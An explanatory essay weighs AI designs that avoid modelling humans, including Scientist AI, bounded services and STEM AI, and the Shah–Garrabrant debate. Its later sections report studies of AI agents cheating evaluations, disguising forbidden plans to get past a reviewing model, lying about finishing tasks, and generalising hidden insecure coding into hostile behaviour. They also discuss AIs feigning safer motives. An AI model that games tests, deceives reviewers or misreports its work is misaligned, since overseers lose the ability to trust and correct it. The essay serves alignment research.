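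Suppose a construction company writes that its tunnel won't flood. Before reading this, the predictor thinks there is a 70% chance that the tunnel is safe. It also expects the company to make the claim 95% of the time if the tunnel is safe and 40% of the time if it isn't. The probability that the tunnel is safe is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 85\%$$

A system that imitates companies would learn to write that the tunnel is safe. The predictor treats that sentence as evidence, whose strength depends on its model of the company. If, under that model, a company with an unsafe tunnel would make the claim only 5% of the time, the predictor's probability that the tunnel is safe would rise to about 98%.

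So Scientist AI needs a very good model of humans, and it has to work out when people are honest. Measurements and proofs help where they exist. Where there are none, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, assume that the predictor will find underlying facts to be the best explanation of what people say. They say experiments still have to confirm this, and that their design only partly solves the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

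The second safeguard is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup. He could make his forecast come true by predicting that Brazil would lose and then playing badly. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so training doesn't reward it for steering events towards its forecasts.

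The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 50, the chance would be at most one in 20,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward, but they have not measured either one. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

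If it worked, Scientist AI would largely address Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, since nothing in its training would push it towards answers that people like. It would do less to prevent harm from a faulty or misused system. The predictor could estimate how likely a message is to persuade a city official, and a program that tried thousands of messages could pick the most effective one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal.

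LawZero's remedy is to have the predictor also estimate the chance that releasing each answer would cause harm. In its example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it. Someone who controls the software could remove this check.

Scientist AI looks more competitive than STEM AI because it can use most of the text that competing systems use and can answer questions about people. Its short-term version differs less from existing systems than the full design does. Bengio and colleagues planned to start by adapting an existing leading model to screen other AI systems' actions, and such a model would already have learned to imitate people.

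### Bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes limiting AI systems' tasks while leaving their knowledge mostly unrestricted. He argues that people could get the benefits of superhuman AI from many separate services, each with a definite job and limited time and resources, without building one agent that pursues long-term goals. An excellent translation system, for example, has to know a great deal about people and what they mean, but its work is finished when it delivers the text.

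In the transit example, one service might forecast passenger numbers, a second might propose routes and a third might look for faults in them, and city officials would choose among the routes. Only the forecasting service would need much information about residents. Drexler didn't try to exclude human models, and thought that planning services could use learned models of what people approve of.

Giving a service a limited job makes it harder for the service to use its knowledge of people for something else. But it doesn't keep that knowledge out of the other services if all three run on copies of one text-trained network. Customers may also prefer a single agent that does the whole job, because passing work between services takes time and loses information. Hubinger noted that the competitiveness of any narrow approach depends on whether people need such general systems.

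### How such a system could make the future go well

Scientist AI and bounded services could help people with a wide range of problems, including social ones. A system without human models would have to improve the world through technology alone. Garrabrant's case for working on one combines three claims:

1. Researchers may be able to build an AGI that only solves problems in fields like physics.
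2. Such a system may be substantially safer than one that models people.
3. Such a system may be enough to "save the world", by which he meant preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI.

All three claims have to be true for the plan to work. With made-up probabilities of 50%, 60% and 10%, the chance is 3%. Garrabrant thought the real figure was high enough to deserve a lot of attention, particularly because he didn't expect any other plan to work. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim. He guessed that a plan based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, which would put this one below 1%.

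The third claim is the hardest to make concrete. In an example Garrabrant called silly, people would use the system to invent brain-scanning technology and extremely powerful computers. They would then scan volunteers and run HCH literally, as a vast tree of emulated people who consult one another. He thought this would be much safer than iterated amplification, which only approximates such a tree.

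The system might not even need to know what a brain is. One participant suggested asking it how to extract as much information as possible from an arbitrary lump of biochemicals. Another possibility was to skip the tree and let emulated safety researchers work for a hundred subjective years in five minutes, which would require running them about ten million times faster than a living person.

The plan postpones human modelling until people can copy a mind instead of having a machine infer one. An emulation is the most detailed human model possible, so running it badly could cause the suffering that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Even accurate copies could go wrong as a group. The participant who suggested emulating researchers expected a small tree of emulations to roughly preserve human values, but feared that ideas would spread through a large one because they were catchy.

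It would also take time. In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic objected that nobody had explained how a STEM AI would help when someone else builds an unrestricted system the following year. Another participant replied that even selfish developers would use the sandbox if it barely reduced performance, or didn't reduce it at all. The critic answered that they would use it only until they wanted the AGI for something like improving medicine. The mathematical results of 2026 make the other participant's reply look weaker, because the leading developers would have to give up a great deal to use the sandbox.

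Technology might instead give the project enough power to stop others. Ben Pace, who took part in the 2021 discussion, thought someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have found a way to use that advantage. Shah doubted this would be easy for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Another participant, Joe Collman, pointed out that a group that took charge would still have to make AI safe afterwards.

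Hubinger suggested that such a lead could pay for a large effort to align other kinds of AI, but he warned that the technology could make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. For example, designing better transistors would be a natural first job for a system without human models, but if rivals could buy the transistors, they would have an easier time building advanced AI that was no safer. A project would therefore have to choose its problems carefully and keep some solutions secret.

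A system without human models might do better to work on chips that let inspectors verify how much computing power a developer is using. This engineering problem requires little knowledge of people, and solving it could help governments enforce an agreement to slow AI development. They would have to reach that agreement first, and a system that knows nothing about people couldn't help them negotiate it.

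## Why human models may be worth their risks

Negotiation requires an AI to know what people want, and Rohin Shah thinks most other useful jobs do too. This is his main reason for accepting human models and trying to manage their dangers.

### How many bits a task needs

Suppose a system starts with $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) equally likely goals, and each of Shah's bits halves that number. A rule favoring plans with little effect on the world might provide 3 bits. That would leave $2^{17}$ (131,072) goals, most of which nobody wants, and the designers would still have to supply 17 bits to single out one goal.

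Shah argues that the most useful systems will be those that get the most information about what people want, interpret it correctly and act sensibly under the remaining uncertainty. Designers who avoid human models have to accept less information and a less useful system. He illustrates the difference by comparing Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

A system can also infer too much from a few bits. If it treats a 3-bit rule about low impact as though it provided all 20 bits, it may do nothing, since almost any action has some effect. Shah was more hopeful about learning from the state of the world, as with the intact vase, because this provides more bits and the system treats them as evidence.

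*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes much of this. Explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, and it is hard to see how to automate turning a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans. Some human thinking skills that designers want to copy may also be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

But Shah's argument assumes too readily that information about wanted behaviour amounts to an understanding of people. Suppose an engineer asks for a transistor that switches 20% faster on the same power, and one design in a million qualifies. Her request supplies about 20 bits of information but reveals almost nothing about her. An assistant picking a birthday present for her sister may also need 20 bits, but these concern what the sister likes and what would embarrass her, which is much more useful for manipulation. The argument is therefore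 strong for tasks that depend on people's tastes and feelings, but much weaker for tasks where a program can measure success.

A system can also ask for the bits of information it lacks. Seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no questions would narrow 131,072 goals to one. In a later exchange about whether an AI must learn all of human values, Shah said he wanted it to behave like a well-motivated personal assistant, who brings an unfamiliar choice to her employer and explains the consequences. Behaving this way takes some knowledge of people, but far less than a complete account of what they value.

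Asking people questions becomes harder when the system can predict their answers. It may predict that a resident will accept a new tram line if it mentions the cost first, but reject the line if it mentions the noise first. Shah suggested that the system should then ask her how to put the question, and choose at random or take an average if that doesn't help. A system without a human model couldn't predict the effect of the order, so it could sway her only by accident.

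### What counts as a small effect

Even the 3-bit rule may need some information about people. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AGI told to fill a cauldron. A low-impact AGI would fill it while affecting as little else as possible, unlike the enchanted broomsticks in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which multiply and keep pouring.

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Stuart Armstrong argued that no purely abstract definition of low impact can work. He imagined an AI with four possible outputs, three of which turn on a coloured light while the fourth starts a nuclear war. Anyone would call the lights the low-impact choices, but a utility function, which scores every outcome, could treat the yellow light as an unimaginable disaster. By that score, starting the war has less impact than turning on the yellow light. A definition that has to work for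 every possible utility function therefore can't rule out the war.

Designers can't avoid this by forbidding irreversible changes, because strictly speaking every change is irreversible. Someone who walks across a room permanently changes its air currents. People care about a broken vase but not about the air currents, so designers have to build in that preference somehow.

Shah replied that researchers often get decent results on problems that have no fully general solution. He expected a capable system's natural concepts to exclude anything as strange as a horror of yellow lights. He thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not that the chance of failure was below one in a billion. Another reader thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly, and that an impact measure should be based on changes in what an agent can achieve.

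Even if Armstrong is right, the human model that low impact requires can be very small. He considered these simplified preferences strictly easier to define than a full account of human values, because people who disagree about morality mostly agree about whether vases and air currents matter. A list that marks 1,000 kinds of thing as important or unimportant holds at most 1,000 bits. An AI could learn from it that people care about broken vases, but not how to keep someone from noticing one.

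Shah objected more broadly that impact measures, containment and most of the other methods Kumar and Garrabrant listed as free of human models are meant to make a system safe but offer no assurance that it will be useful. He thought a system that used them would still have to model humans to be worth having. Software tools with formal specifications might be an exception, he thought, but he expected their usefulness to reach a limit.

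### Feedback on reasoning

People can judge a system by its results alone or also by the reasoning behind them. If a chip-design system gets feedback only on results, it may learn to exploit an error in its simulator, because designs that do so score well. An engineer giving process-level feedback reads the system's reasoning and can mark the step that exploits the error as wrong. With enough of this feedback, the system may learn to reason in ways that engineers recognise. But it will also learn about the engineers, including which steps they check closely and which they skim.

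Shah began his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant by claiming that iterated amplification could produce an extremely capable physics system that didn't know much about people. Garrabrant answered that in amplification, people oversee the work as well as solve problems. Even if their method for solving equations had nothing especially human about it, their oversight would reveal a lot about them. This argument led to Shah's concession about physics systems, and he later said he hadn't appreciated the point when the conversation began.

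He noted that designers could run amplification or debate by judging results alone, but both men expected the people most excited about these methods to lose interest in that version. If no one judges the reasoning, debate becomes an ordinary two-player game, like those AlphaZero plays against itself.

Shah's figures for the effect of such feedback, a tenfold increase for physics and 1% for marketing, are illustrative, but the same amount of learning could produce both. Suppose the feedback teaches any system 900 bits about its overseers. A physics system that started with 100 bits about people would end up with 1,000, ten times as many, while a marketing system that started with 90,000 would gain 1%.

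The percentages can therefore hide that both systems have learned the same amount about the people in charge of them. Garrabrant agreed that the marketing system would gain little information overall, but still felt that the feedback brought it somewhat closer to manipulation.

Garrabrant considered alien reasoning and manipulation different kinds of danger because they come from different failures of understanding. Better tools for decoding unfamiliar reasoning would reduce the first danger but might not reduce the second, because addressing manipulation requires telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

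He suspected that the risks of avoiding human models were more uncertain, so research might show that they were smaller than they seemed. Shah, who was more optimistic about oversight, was fairly comfortable with the risks of amplification.

Process-level feedback might not have to reveal as much about people. Garrabrant thought a good version of amplification should work almost as well with well-intentioned aliens in place of the people, because it relies on them for a sound way of breaking problems into parts. He had some hope for a version in which people follow strict procedures, and he considered amplification one of the best plans he had seen. But strict procedures may keep an overseer from acting on a vague sense that something is wrong, which could be her only warning of a new kind of mistake.

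### Help with alignment research

STEM AI would be of little help with alignment research, because a system can hardly study how to make AI do what people want if it isn't allowed to reason about people. It could prove theorems for researchers, but if its designers also forbid reasoning about agents in general, it may not be allowed to work even on the mathematics of idealised agents.

Systems trained on human text can already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included sycophancy, deception, power seeking and exploiting a flawed measure of success. Many of the ten are defined by how an AI treats people.

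Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it. After another model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five tests.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the improvements, where each improvement is the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that the new method closes. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests, its score is

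$$\sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.33$$

An ordinary average would give 0.47. A method that failed completely on one test scored zero, so agents couldn't succeed by perfecting the model's behaviour on a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Giving agents a human idea to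 start from didn't improve their results.

In a more realistic trial, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for this same audit, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

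Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

These results show that systems with human models can be useful for safety work when someone has already defined the failure and built a good test for it. They provide little evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

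Much of alignment research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

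This is Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, applied to the research meant to make AI safe. AIs doing this research may also make mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining evidence is another difficult task. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If a hidden assumption they share makes them all fail together in 5% of cases, all three miss it about 50 times as often. AI researchers running on copies of one model are more likely to share assumptions than people are. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here the first clear sign could be a dangerous system already in use.

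Human researchers make errors of judgement too, so this isn't a reason to refuse AI help. But it means the help is most reliable where people can measure the result, which is also where a system without human models has the least trouble. For harder judgements, Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches, both with serious unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope their good judgement carries over, or break hard tasks into parts that people can check.

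### Who could afford to go without

In his response to the 2019 post, Shah accepted that someone could probably build an AI without human models. But he argued that avoiding them is a useful strategy only if developers hold back from building the most useful AI until they have solved the problems that come with human models. He saw two ways this could happen: the world coordinates very strongly, or a single developer or group with shared aims gets far enough ahead to stop everyone else.

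In the second case, he argued, today's research on avoiding human models would matter little once a developer had secured its lead, because the developer could then take its time over safety. The research would have to help earlier, while the developer was using its AI to secure the lead. An AI without human models couldn't predict how society would respond to its actions, so people would have to make the plan themselves and use the AI for narrow advantages, such as a powerful new technology. Its safety measures would also have to be loose enough to let it help with something so drastic.

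Coordination looks somewhat more likely than it did in 2019. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The same month, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

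These events show that leading developers will sometimes accept delay for the sake of safety, but Shah's premise requires them to give up their most useful kind of system, perhaps for many years, and to keep to this while rivals are tempted to break the agreement. A company that stops for a few weeks and then resumes training on human text hasn't moved towards avoiding human models. Governments haven't imposed anything like this either. MercoPress reported in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (September 2026) on an agreement that relies on the companies' willingness to comply.

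A general slowdown would also give researchers more time to improve oversight of systems that model humans. It would favour avoiding human models only if it changed what developers trained on, for example by restricting the most powerful systems to simulated data. The pauses of 2026 therefore make the coordination Shah described a little more plausible, but they do not answer most of his objection.

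### Whether understanding people leads to good values

A system can't learn to avoid deceiving people unless it can represent someone who holds a false belief. More generally, training can direct a system towards honesty or kindness only if it can form those concepts, and human text is full of them. Shah remarked that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already knew a great deal about human values, possibly more than he did. The hope is that modest further training can get such a system to act on what it understands, including in situations its training never covered.

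In the 2021 conversation, Shah was somewhat optimistic, with many caveats, that training usually produces the intended behaviour in new situations. No public study seems to directly test whether a better understanding of people makes this more likely, but several results from 2025 and 2026 are relevant.

Some results are encouraging. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found carried over to unseen tests, to longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. The Opus 4.8 trial used few examples, as one would expect if the model already had the relevant concepts and needed only a push towards them. However, when agents optimised for just one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests that a model can learn to pass an honesty test without becoming more honest in general.

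A model's understanding of people can also help bad behaviour spread from one task to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the users in the examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the training had no such effect.

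The model seems to have inferred what kind of assistant would secretly write bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. A system without a human model would probably have learned only to write bad code. So a human model may help both good and bad behaviour generalise from training, and developers have to be careful about what their training implies about the assistant's character, as well as which behaviour it rewards.

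Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect in a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model also behaved worse in other settings, but much less so if its training instructions had said that cheating was acceptable. Developers may therefore be able to use a model's understanding of people to limit the damage.

Knowing what people want also doesn't ensure that a system will do it. Bowkis and colleagues report that on programming tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Such tasks are designed to provoke this kind of behavior, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. But both models had learned from vast amounts of human writing and could almost certainly have explained why it's wrong to lie about finishing a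 task.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* also mentions signs of "fitness-seeking" in existing models, a family of motives that includes wanting a high score from a grader. It argues that some of these motives would be easy to satisfy, because developers could give the model the score it wants. That might make such a model safer to work with, but it would manage unintended motives, when the hope was that training would produce the intended ones.

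Safety may not require a system to share human values deeply. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an AI's motives can be quite unlike ours as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has a dangerous opportunity. A strong aversion to certain kinds of action might be enough, even if it were based on strange concepts.

This lowers the standard that learned values have to meet, but some familiar problems remain. If an AI still wants some long-term result, it may look for the nearest plan that its aversions don't rule out. If it refuses to lie to a city council, it might tell the council only the true facts that favour its plan. It might also pretend to have safer motives than it does. Preventing the selective use of facts requires the AI to understand what it means to mislead someone, so designers who rely on learned aversions will usually need a human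 model, even if the AI's motives aren't very human.

The evidence so far suggests that training can make systems that understand people behave considerably better, often in situations the training didn't cover. But it doesn't yet do this reliably enough for anyone to assume that a much more capable system will turn out as intended.

### Keeping both routes open

Shah agreed with Kumar and Garrabrant that practical research on safety without human models was neglected, but thought this was because it mattered only in a very particular set of futures. In his view, someone who wanted to avoid human models would do better to work on bringing about those futures.

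Whether neglect is reason enough to work on safety without human models depends on how much less likely that approach is to succeed. Suppose 300 people work on safety with human models and 3 on safety without them, and that doubling either group would produce about the same amount of progress in its field. One more person would then add about 100 times as much progress in the smaller group. This would roughly offset a hundredfold gap in the chance of success, and Shah thought the gap was at least about that large. If the larger group had 30 people, neglect would offset only a tenfold gap, and on his estimate the extra person should join the larger group.

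Garrabrant's other reason was that he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan and wanted to keep several options open. If one approach has a 20% chance of working and another a 10% chance, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 28%. But a second option helps only if people can find out which approach works before they build something dangerous. The chance is also lower than 28% if work on one approach makes the other less likely to succeed.

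Garrabrant and Shah's general outlooks explain much of their disagreement. Unlike Garrabrant, Shah thought existing methods had a good chance of working, so he wanted to improve the path AI development was already on. He spoke of plans that could halve the risk. After the conversation, he was slightly more interested in avoiding human models, because process-level feedback might add unnecessary risk, but he still wouldn't have put resources into doing so.

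Automated research could make it cheaper to explore neglected ideas. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. But their agents need a score to improve, and nobody has a trustworthy measure of how much a system knows about people. A good measure would therefore help this line of research more than another proposal that nobody can test.

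Shah and Garrabrant do agree that AI for physics and engineering is less likely to lead to manipulation than AI for sales and marketing. A developer can act on this without settling whether oversight will work or whether human text is safe to train on.

One reader of the 2019 post imagined a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. That model predicts something about human behaviour, but nobody would expect it to start planning perfect crimes. A sales system is riskier, not just because it has more information about people, but because it succeeds by changing what they decide. The better it gets at this, the harder it becomes to tell good service from manipulation.
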